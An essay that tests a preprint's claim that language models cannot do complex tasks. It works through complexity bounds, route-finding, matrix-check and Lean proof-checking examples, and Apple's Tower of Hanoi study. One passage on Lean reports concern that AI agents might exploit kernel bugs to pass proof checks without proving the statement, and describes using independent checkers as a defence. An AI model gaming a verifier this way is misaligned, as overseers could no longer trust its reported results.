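The limit N²·d applies to the work of producing a single token, while Theorem 1 is about a whole response, which may run to thousands of tokens. Sikka and Sikka know that a model writes one token at a time, and they apply the limit to each token separately in their first example. But in the proof, they use the same limit for everything the model does.

### The work behind a whole answer

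Hillel Wayne, a software engineer who writes about formal methods, objected to this step in a January 2026 comment on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers. He compared the step to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. A processor sorts a longer list by running for more cycles, and a model can similarly run more passes.

If a model reads a prompt of N tokens and generates t more, and the program around it stores earlier results, the total work in the Sikkas' notation is O((N + t)²·d). If t is zero, this equals their limit. With a 1,000-token prompt and 100,000 generated tokens, it is about 10,000 times their limit. The length of the prompt doesn't determine t, so it doesn't determine the total work.

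Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that extra tokens help. The first is that reasoning models have far fewer tokens available than many complex tasks would take. This may often be true, but it depends on how many tokens a company lets its model generate, so it can't show that a model will fail "unavoidably". The second, more fundamental reason is that each step of the reasoning is still subject to the old limit, and a single step may require more work than the limit allows. If some tasks always contained such a step, no number of extra tokens would be enough.

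### Splitting a computation into small steps

A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News similarly argued that reasoning works only for problems that split into chunks of quadratic complexity, so that the model can write each chunk's result into its context and go on to the next. The commenter didn't know of a theorem about problems that can't be split this way, but found it intuitively obvious that they exist.

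Every problem that a computer can solve splits into much smaller pieces than that. A single step of a Turing machine changes at most one symbol on each tape, and a longer computation has more steps, not larger ones. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 2,500 single-digit products and a series of additions, each of which breaks down further into machine steps. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that writes one token per machine step, and the work for each token fits into a fixed number of layers.

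Each pass still has to find the few facts it needs in a growing text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives a construction in which the transformer writes out the positions of all the machine's heads after every r steps. Between these records, the transformer calculates a head's current position by adding the moves made since the last record, at most r of them, to the recorded position. Because r is also the number of bits available for positions, r = 20 is enough for a text of about a million tokens.

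A real model can also process only a limited stretch of text at a time, its context window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), which appeared a month before the Sikkas' preprint, covers this case with a network whose size and numerical precision are the same for all inputs. Whenever the network writes a token, the oldest one drops out of the window, so the network has to copy anything it still needs before that happens. To simulate a machine with s memory cells, it needs a window proportional to s and writes on the order of s tokens per machine step. The paper also proves the converse, that a network with a window of length s can't solve anything that requires substantially more than s memory cells.

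The window therefore limits a model's memory, not its running time. Wayne also wrote that a model can solve any decidable problem with enough predictions, meaning any yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly. That is right only if the window can grow too.

Copying the whole memory at every step is very slow. A machine with 1,000 memory cells that runs for a million steps would take around a billion tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced the tokens per step from about s, the number of memory cells, to about s^(1/k), where k can be any whole number if the network has enough attention heads and layers. For a million cells, that is 100 tokens per step with k = 3 and 10 with k = 6, ignoring constant factors.

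*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reduces the number of tokens further by running the same block of layers several times before writing each token. If the block runs L times, the network can do the same work while writing one token for every L steps of the simulation.

A trained model may still attempt too much in one pass and make a mistake, but nothing in the Sikkas' argument forces it to.

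### An upper bound in place of a lower bound

Theorem 1 applies to tasks "of complexity O(n³) or higher". But O(n³) is an upper bound, so many very easy tasks satisfy it, including adding up n numbers, which is O(n) and therefore also O(n³). Read literally, the theorem implies that no language model can add up a list of numbers.

This is a common slip. *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard textbook, includes an exercise on why it is meaningless to say that an algorithm's running time is "at least O(n²)", and Grinnell College (2024) assigned it as homework.

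Sikka and Sikka evidently mean tasks that take at least n³ steps, since elsewhere they call this the tasks' "minimum computational complexity". The usual notation for that is Ω(n³). With Ω in place of O, the theorem no longer covers addition, but the proof still has a gap. The theorem requires only that n be smaller than the prompt's length, N. A 1,000-token prompt might describe a task with n = 50, which takes 125,000 steps, while N²·d for the Llama model is about three billion. Even if the task fills almost the entire prompt, n³ exceeds N²·d only when n exceeds d.

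Web Directions, a company that runs conferences for web developers, quotes the theorem differently in its 2026 essay *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*. There, the task has complexity O(N³) and the condition is that d is smaller than N. This wording differs from the preprint's current version but would close the gap, because N³ is larger than N²·d whenever N is larger than d.

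### Which problems are hard

To apply the corrected theorem to a task, one needs a proof that the task requires that many steps. Sikka and Sikka rely on the time hierarchy theorem for this but never connect their examples to the artificial problem that its proof constructs.

Theorists regard this connection as the hard part. In slides for a lecture at MIT, the complexity theorist Virginia Vassilevska Williams states the hierarchy theorem and then notes that it is "completely unclear" how to show that a particular problem solvable in time n^c can't be solved with a slightly smaller exponent. Her example is SAT, the problem of finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most theorists believe that SAT takes exponential time, but nobody had ruled out a linear-time algorithm. Lecture notes from 2019 by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics make the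 same point about 3-SAT, a restricted version of the problem, for which existing techniques couldn't rule out even a quadratic-time algorithm.

The Sikkas' route-planning example has a similar gap. A proof that finding the shortest round trip takes exponential time would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved.

Both sets of notes predate OpenAI's lower bound of about n^2.25 operations for multiplying matrices by arithmetic alone, but that bound gives the Sikkas' proof little support. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that lists them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. The required work therefore grows only as N^1.125, far more slowly than N².

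At least one problem on the Sikkas' list has been proved to be hard. The problem is to decide whether a Petri net, a simple model of processes that run in parallel, can get from one given state to another. In 2021 theorists proved that the time this takes grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. So no computer, with or without a language model, can solve the problem for all large inputs in a reasonable time.

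The Sikkas' token-composition example also has a lower bound that is easy to prove. Listing nᵏ strings takes at least nᵏ steps because each one has to be written. But a model that writes the list generates at least one token per string, so the number of passes grows with the task.

### Fixed models and limited inputs

The notations O and Ω describe how work grows as inputs get longer without limit, but they don't determine the amount of work at any particular length. Theorem 1 sets no minimum input size, so it covers even the multiplication of two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications and four additions by the schoolbook method.

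A fixed model can also use results computed before it receives a prompt. It may correctly answer that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime because this fact appeared in its training data, without testing any divisors. In principle, a large enough table could hold the right answer to every prompt that fits into a model's context window, because there are only finitely many. Nobody could build such a table, but a theorem about inputs of unlimited length can't establish how much a real model can solve using stored results.

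Sikka and Sikka have an answer to each of these points. Their definition of hallucination is broad enough to cover a model that remembers that a number is prime, because the model didn't carry out the test. Their prompt that asks for X floating-point operations doesn't rely on growing inputs, because they can choose an X that is too large for any given model and response. But the same trick works against any machine that has to stop after a fixed time, including an ordinary laptop.

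### Work done by other programs

Theorem 1 explicitly includes agents, most of which can run code. Suppose an agent has to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard algorithm is three nested loops, which a model can write in perhaps a hundred tokens. For 10,000 points, the program takes about a trillion steps. The model generates the same hundred tokens whether the network has ten points or 10,000, and if the distances are in a file, the model doesn't have to read them.

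The Web Directions essay accepts the theorem as true of a single forward pass, but its main objection is that the theorem implies almost nothing about models with tools. That objection is sound, but the essay accepts the proof too readily. The proof has gaps even for a single pass, as the confusion between n and N shows.

The Sikkas' best reply is that they were writing about language models on their own, and that they recommend composite systems. A defender could add that tools have limits too, since the model has to write the right program and no program makes the Petri net problem easy. These limits are good reasons for caution, but neither follows from the N²·d limit on the model's arithmetic.

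### A version that holds

A correct theorem of this kind follows from the upper bound that Merrill and Sabharwal proved for transformers with a chain of thought. With an input of n tokens and a chain of t tokens, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in about n² + t² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

Some problems need n³ time, meaning that no Turing machine can solve them substantially faster. If a transformer could solve such a problem with t tokens, the Turing machine that imitates the transformer would solve it in about n² + t² steps, so n² + t² must be at least about n³. For long inputs, n² is negligible compared with n³, so t² must be at least about n³, and t must be at least about n^1.5.

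A chain whose length is proportional to the input is therefore too short. If the transformer writes ten tokens for every token of input, n² + t² is 101n², and n³ is larger whenever n is above 101. A bigger multiple, or the constant factors left out here, would only raise the input length at which n³ becomes larger.

The time hierarchy theorem now does the job it was made for. It guarantees that there are problems a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps but not in substantially fewer. By the other half of Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a transformer can solve such a problem with about n³ tokens, under their idealised assumptions. The number of tokens it really needs lies somewhere in between:

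| Input length n | Tokens needed, at least about n^1.5 | Tokens that are enough, about n³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. At n = 1,000, the logarithmic factors alone could lower the minimum from 31,600 to a few thousand.

If t is zero, the same argument gives the single-pass result the Sikkas were looking for. Some problems that take n³ time can't be solved by any transformer in a single pass, at least for long enough inputs. This doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. By contrast, the proof that a single pass stays within TC0 doesn't by itself show that any polynomial-time problem is unsolvable in a single pass, because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P.

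The argument also works for harder problems. If a problem needs n⁴ time, the chain must have at least about n² tokens. If it needs 2ⁿ time, the minimum is about 2^(n/2), which is around 10¹⁵ tokens for an input of length 100. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a second bound, based on memory. A transformer that writes t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine with about t memory cells (plus a logarithmic term), so a problem that needs n² cells requires a chain of at least about n² tokens.

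Merrill and Sabharwal apply their time bound to a natural problem, deciding whether a text follows the rules of a context-free grammar, in which phrases can nest inside one another as brackets do. The best known algorithms take about as long as multiplying two matrices, or about n^2.25 steps for a text of n tokens. If nothing much faster exists, a chain proportional to the length of the text isn't enough for every such grammar. But nobody has proved that nothing faster exists, and even if that is true, the minimum chain length would grow only as n^1.125, which is roughly 2,000 tokens for a text of 1,000.

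The theorem implies that if a model's reasoning is capped at a fixed multiple of the prompt's length, then for some problems the model must give wrong answers once the inputs are long enough, however well it is trained. A cap that grows faster than n^1.5 avoids this bound but doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed.

"Long enough" can be very long, because the constant factors include the size of the model. The Llama model that the Sikkas measured performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, plus the comparisons between tokens. If it writes a chain as long as its prompt, and each step of the task takes one operation, the task's n³ steps exceed the model's total operations only when the prompt is longer than about 700,000 tokens. That is more than five times the model's context window. Below that length, counting operations can't show that the model will fail, though it may well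 fail for other reasons, such as doing too much of its work in parallel.

The theorem also concerns only exact answers to every possible input. A delivery company that accepts a route two percent longer than the shortest has given its agent a different problem, which may be much easier.

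## The paper's examples and its claim about checking, worked with numbers

Sikka and Sikka could be right about their example tasks even with a faulty proof. They give few numbers for those tasks, and filling in actual sizes considerably changes the assessment of them.

### Listing strings and counting them

With two tokens, A and B, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of length 20, and writing them all takes about 21 million tokens. Each step is easy, since AABA follows AAAB and AABB follows AABA in the same way that an odometer advances by one. But the list is very long, and it is equally long for every machine. A computer that prints a billion letters a second would need about 12 hours for the strings of length 40 and more than 2,000 years for those of length 60, so at that length the full list is out of reach for supercomputers as well as language models.

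The Sikkas make the same claim about "any variant" of this task, including counting the strings. But you can count the strings without listing them. There are nᵏ, which you can compute quickly by repeated squaring. Computing 2²⁰, for example, takes five multiplications, which give 4, 16, 32, 1,024 and 1,048,576. With 50 tokens and strings of length 100, the count has 170 digits, or about two lines of text.

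The Sikkas' counting problem isn't hard, though some counting problems are. For example, nobody knows a fast way to count the round trips through a road network in which only some pairs of towns have a direct road.

### Multiplying matrices

For two 100 × 100 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 1 million multiplications. A prompt that lists their entries has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, and the Sikkas' limit of N²·d is d times that. The example is therefore well within their own limit. The gap widens for larger n × n matrices, because N² grows as n⁴ and the number of multiplications only as n³.

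The Sikkas expect the model to fail once the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of its vocabulary. They don't explain why vocabulary size should matter, since a model can write a large number with several tokens. For the Llama model they measured, such matrices would have more than 128,256 rows and columns, and the prompt would need at least 33 billion tokens, while the context windows they mention hold about a million.

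A defender of the paper could shorten the prompt by defining the matrices with a rule, but Theorem 1 wouldn't cover that prompt. With a rule such as "the entry in row i and column j is the remainder when i times j is divided by 7", forty tokens could describe matrices with a million rows. The theorem requires n to be smaller than N, and here n is a million and N is forty.

Being able to perform enough operations doesn't guarantee a correct answer. To multiply two 100 × 100 matrices, a model has to write 10,000 entries, each the sum of 100 products. If it gets each entry right 99.9 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole product will be right about once in 22,000 attempts. That is a good reason not to rely on a language model alone to multiply large matrices, but it is unrelated to the N²·d limit on operations.

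The schoolbook method also isn't the fastest. Strassen's method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and it also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers. Applied ten times, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. In October 2026, OpenAI reached an exponent of 2.25, which is lower than Strassen's. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) has since provided an algorithm.

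OpenAI's November paper also gives a minimum for each matrix size. As Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, any method based on arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 100 that is 15,812, about a sixtieth of the number the schoolbook method uses. Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the exponent describes how fast the number of operations grows, not the running time at ordinary sizes.

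### The shortest route through 20 cities

A round trip through 20 cities has 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. The Sikkas round this to 10¹⁷. A computer that compared a billion routes per second would take nearly two years to compare all 6 × 10¹⁶.

Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster exact method in the early 1960s. Suppose a route starts in Athens, goes through Berlin, Cairo and Dublin in some order, and then reaches Edinburgh. The three middle cities can be visited in six orders. The order doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so only the shortest of the six can be part of the shortest round trip. The method keeps that one and discards the other five, along with every complete route that contains them.

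The Held–Karp method does this for every set of cities and every possible last city in the set, starting with the smallest sets. It builds each table entry by adding one leg to the stored results for sets with one city fewer. For 20 cities, the table has about 5 million entries. The standard estimate of the work is n²·2ⁿ, or about 4 × 10⁸ steps, but an exact count of the comparisons gives only about 45 million. A laptop can do the calculation in a few seconds at most. Bortin (2026), in *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming*, derived a version of the method in a form that a computer can check for logical errors.

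| Cities | Possible routes | Held–Karp steps, about n²·2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10¹² |
| 40 | 1 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A prompt that gives the distances between 20 cities might have 1,000 tokens, which makes N²·d about three billion for the Llama model. So this example also fits the Sikkas' budget at the size they chose. With a few more cities it would not fit, because each additional city roughly doubles the work. At 40 cities, a computer doing a billion steps per second would take about three weeks.

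The Sikkas reach their much larger number by stipulating that the checker may use no precomputed bounds or other shortcuts. They conclude that it must compare the claimed route with every other one. That doesn't follow even on their terms, because the Held–Karp method finds the exact answer from the given distances alone, without comparing every route. In practice, nobody checking whether a route is the shortest would accept the stipulation, because people use bounds to do that.

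### Proving that no shorter route exists

Checking a route's length takes little more than addition, but checking that no route is shorter requires a different kind of argument. A small case shows how that argument can avoid going through the alternatives.

Four towns sit at the corners of a square with 10 km sides. Any round trip uses two roads at each town, and the two shortest roads at each town are 10 km each, so the total over the four towns is at least 80 km. This total counts every road in the trip twice, once at each end, so no round trip can be shorter than 40 km. The trip around the square is exactly 40 km, so it is the shortest. This proof doesn't require measuring the two routes that use the diagonals.

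For larger problems the bound comes from linear programming, a method for minimising a total under a set of simple rules. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how it works. The program gives each connection between two stops a value from 0 to 1, and a real tour has 1 for every connection it uses and 0 for the rest. The values at each stop must add up to two. The values of the connections leading out of any group of stops must add up to at least two, since a tour has to enter and leave the group. Every tour obeys these rules, so the smallest total length they allow can't exceed the length of the shortest tour. The solution often contains fractions, such as 0.5 for a road. The program then adds further rules that all tours obey, which raises the bound. When this no longer helps enough, it splits the problem in two, for instance into tours that use a certain road and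 tours that don't, and finds a bound for each.

This approach dates from 1954. By the time of Applegate, Bixby and colleagues' *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, it had solved a case with 13,509 cities and was the only known tool for cases with more than several hundred. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the 2005–06 solution of a chip-design problem. In 2025 the Waterloo researchers proved that a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars was the shortest possible.

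Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in fast approximate methods, had found that tour within about a day of receiving the data. His first attempt, after an hour, was only 0.09 percent longer. The proof took another two months, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time. So the Sikkas are right that checking can be harder than producing a solution for this kind of problem, if producing a solution means finding the best tour without knowing it is the best.

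The size of a problem is a poor guide to how hard this proof will be. The computation for a tour of 49,687 British pubs, reported in 2018, took about 250 processor-years, nearly six times as much as the one for the larger Korean tour. The researchers had improved their methods by the time of the Korean tour, but they caution that they may also have been lucky with the Korean data.

Nobody has proved that a much faster general method is impossible. One of the best-known conjectures about such limits is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved it. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that the result would neither make P equal to NP nor provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

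### When checking is cheaper than solving

The Sikkas extend their claim beyond routes to tasks that take n³ steps or more. They argue that reliably checking the result of such a task "in general" takes at least as many steps. Wayne called this a standard confusion of solving time with verification time, because a problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. As far as anyone knows, the hardest problems in NP are like this.

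Suppose an agent has to fit 200 exams into 20 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 20²⁰⁰ possible timetables, a 261-digit number, and no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case. A second agent can check a proposed timetable by going through the pairs of exams that share a slot, at most 19,900 of them, and looking for any student who takes both.

Wayne's objection refutes the general claim, but not the Sikkas' route example. A route's length is easy to measure, but to show that the route is the shortest, an agent needs evidence that no shorter one exists. Nobody knows a form of that evidence that is always short.

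The other business tasks on the Sikkas' list split in the same way. A checker can quickly confirm that a crew schedule covers every flight and breaks no rest rules, but confirming that no schedule is cheaper takes much longer. Sometimes optimality is easy to check too. If a warehouse has to pack goods with a total volume of 9.2 bins, it needs at least ten bins. When an agent proposes a packing with ten, the checker can confirm that it is optimal by adding up the volumes and making sure everything fits.

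Model checking has a similar asymmetry. A system of 30 components with two states each has about a billion possible states. If an agent reports that the system can crash, it can supply the sequence of steps that leads to the crash, and a checker can replay it. If the agent reports that the system can't crash, the checker may have to explore every state. The checker can avoid this if the agent also supplies an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a crash. The checker then examines each kind of step once. Finding a suitable invariant may be very hard, but the agent has to do that, not the checker.

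Route solvers can divide the work in the same way. A program that has proved a tour optimal can save the numbers behind each of its bounds, and a checker can redo that arithmetic without searching for good bounds again.

### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Matrix multiplication, the Sikkas' example, has one of the simplest fast checks, devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree.

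Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent has written 51 instead of 50. If the checker draws r = (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The agent's matrix times r is (41, 94), so the checker catches the mistake. The draw (0, 1) would also catch it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

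A round catches any error with a probability of at least one half, however large the matrices are. Each wrong entry is multiplied by one element of r. Whatever the rest of r is, changing that element from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two values exposes the error.

For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications of numbers. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. After 20 rounds the checker has done 60 million multiplications, and the probability that it has missed an error is below one in a million. Ten more rounds bring that probability below one in a billion.

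The checker has to choose its random numbers after the agent has given its answer, because an agent that knew them in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes. The checker also has to allow for small differences if the program rounds its numbers, but neither condition is difficult to meet.

The three matrices have 3n² entries, so one round of Freivalds' check takes only about as many multiplications as there are numbers to read. This contradicts the Sikkas' assumption that checking an n³ task must take about n³ steps. By OpenAI's lower bound, any arithmetic method for computing the product needs at least about n^2.25 operations as matrices grow, while a round of the check takes only about n². So for large enough matrices, checking the product with a tiny chance of error provably takes fewer operations than computing it.

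### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs offer the same advantage for a much wider range of claims. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This check has far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software such as the widely used Lean.

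In Lean, a theorem is a piece of code with a name, a statement and a proof. The proof has to justify each step by a rule or by something already proved. If one line proves that P implies Q and another proves P, a third can conclude Q. To check this, the software only has to confirm that the two Ps match, not work out which lines would be useful. Whoever wrote the proof may have tried thousands of dead ends, but the file doesn't include them, so the work of checking depends on the length of the finished proof and the computations it requires.

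Lean also lets authors leave gaps in proofs. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, shows this with a theorem that 2 = 2. Writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean treat the goal as finished, whether the statement is true or false. Anyone relying on a proof therefore has to check that it doesn't contain "sorry".

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, so users need not trust the rest of Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel during 2026, and some people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to. The defence is to export the proof and run it through several independent checkers, on the assumption that they won't all have the same bug. There were 36 such checkers in early December.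 Breitner wrote one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that producing it took months of work with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the code builds.

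The volunteers followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared them.
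- Is the proof valid? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. They worked from an export that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

Only the first question requires understanding number theory, and it concerns a short definition rather than the 17 million lines. Torres notes that the checkers don't explain why the hypothesis is true. However, they can verify the proof without understanding it.

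It is easy to neglect whether the formal statement matches the paper's. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard writes that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a 1960 conjecture in algebra, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem. Maier found a smaller mismatch in the lower bound for matrix multiplication, where the formal statement excludes division and the paper allows it. This makes little difference to the exponent, but Lean didn't check the minimum for each particular size.

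The second agent in the Sikkas' argument therefore doesn't have to be a language model. One agent can search for a proof by any method, and an ordinary program can check the result. The same approach works for software, the case that concerns the Sikkas most, if someone can specify exactly what a program should do and the agent can prove that the program does it.

### Tasks without a cheap check

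The Sikkas' pessimism about checking is fully justified for one problem on their list, the Petri net problem. If every "yes" answer to it came with evidence checkable in polynomial time, the problem would be in NP, and a computer could solve it in exponential time by trying every possible piece of evidence. But the 2021 lower bound shows that solving the problem takes far longer. So some "yes" answers have no evidence that is quick to check, whether the checker is a language model, a person or a conventional program.

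Other tasks may have no quick check, though nobody has proved this. Typical examples are claims that something doesn't exist, such as a timetable without clashes or a cheaper crew schedule. Claims about the best move in a board game (on boards of unlimited size) are also examples, because a winning plan has to work against every reply the opponent could make. Individual cases can still have short proofs, as the ten-bin warehouse does.

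Much of the work that companies want to give agents is hard to check because the prompt lacks the necessary facts, and no amount of computation can supply them. Complexity theory doesn't address this problem. A second agent can quickly redo the arithmetic in a tax return, but it can't tell from the return whether a dinner was a business meeting. It can confirm that a flight arrives before noon and costs less than the limit, but not that the traveller would have chosen it over a later one.

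## Reasoning models and long computations, June 2025 to 2026

In principle, a transformer can carry out any computation if it can write enough tokens and reread them. Sikka and Sikka argue that commercial reasoning models are still bad at long computations, because each step uses the same limited operation and the models have too few tokens for many complex tasks. The preprint's only experimental evidence about reasoning models is a June 2025 study from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

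### The Tower of Hanoi

The Sikkas single out one of the study's puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't go to the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. So the player moves n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

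Finding the next move is easy, however. A standard procedure alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed rotation and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow a simple procedure for a long time. The Sikkas write that the puzzle inherently takes exponential time, which is true only because the list of moves is exponentially long, like the list of strings in their first example.

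### Where the models failed

The Apple researchers used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a single row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

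"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs of people, although the solution takes just 11 moves.

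As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first produced longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse the chains got shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size even when the researchers put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt.

The first mistake often came early. With eight disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks within about the first 100 of 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

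The models in Apple's study failed far below the limit that the Sikkas derived. For a 500-token prompt and the Llama model the Sikkas measured, N²·d is 768 million operations, while the eight-disk puzzle takes 255 simple moves. A shortage of operations in the Sikkas' sense therefore doesn't explain the failures.

### The dispute over the test

A reply appeared on 10 June 2025. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

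One of the objections was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. They left out those sizes in a revised version, and pointed out that the models had mostly failed at solvable sizes too, from three pairs upward.

Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens per move, the solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for thirteen takes about 82,000, which is more than the budget allowed. The Apple researchers also removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models had failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen explained this by saying that models cut long answers short, and the reply quotes one that stopped "to avoid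 making this too long". This could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not an illegal move at step 40.

The Blocks World prompt specified the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen noted that finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have put effort into something the test didn't require.

Lawsen then asked the models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, rather than list the moves directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for the full list. Lawsen ran only a few trials, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

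Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. They compared the test to an exam where students must solve integrals by hand, even though software could do it instantly. Testing models without code is a reasonable way to study what they can do alone. But the Sikkas extend their conclusion to agents, and an agent that can run code doesn't need to list 32,767 moves itself.

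### How small errors add up

A model that follows the right procedure can still fail a long puzzle by making an occasional mistake. If it gets each move wrong with probability e, independently of the others, its chance of completing M moves without a mistake is (1 − e)^M. That chance is one half when e is about 0.69/M, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Disks | Moves | Error rate that gives even odds | Tokens for the list, at 10 per move |
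|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 45 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 1 in 370 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,500 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1 in 47,000 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.5 million | 10.5 million |

For twenty disks, the error rate per move has to be below about 7 in 10 million. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong would solve the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 percent of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally accurate on every move.

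The Apple researchers considered a related explanation, that programs usually choose each token partly at random, so a long answer has more chances to go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles with this randomness. When the researchers switched it off, the model's performance still collapsed at eight disks. Random choices were therefore probably not the main problem, but a network can still make mistakes when its input fully determines its output.

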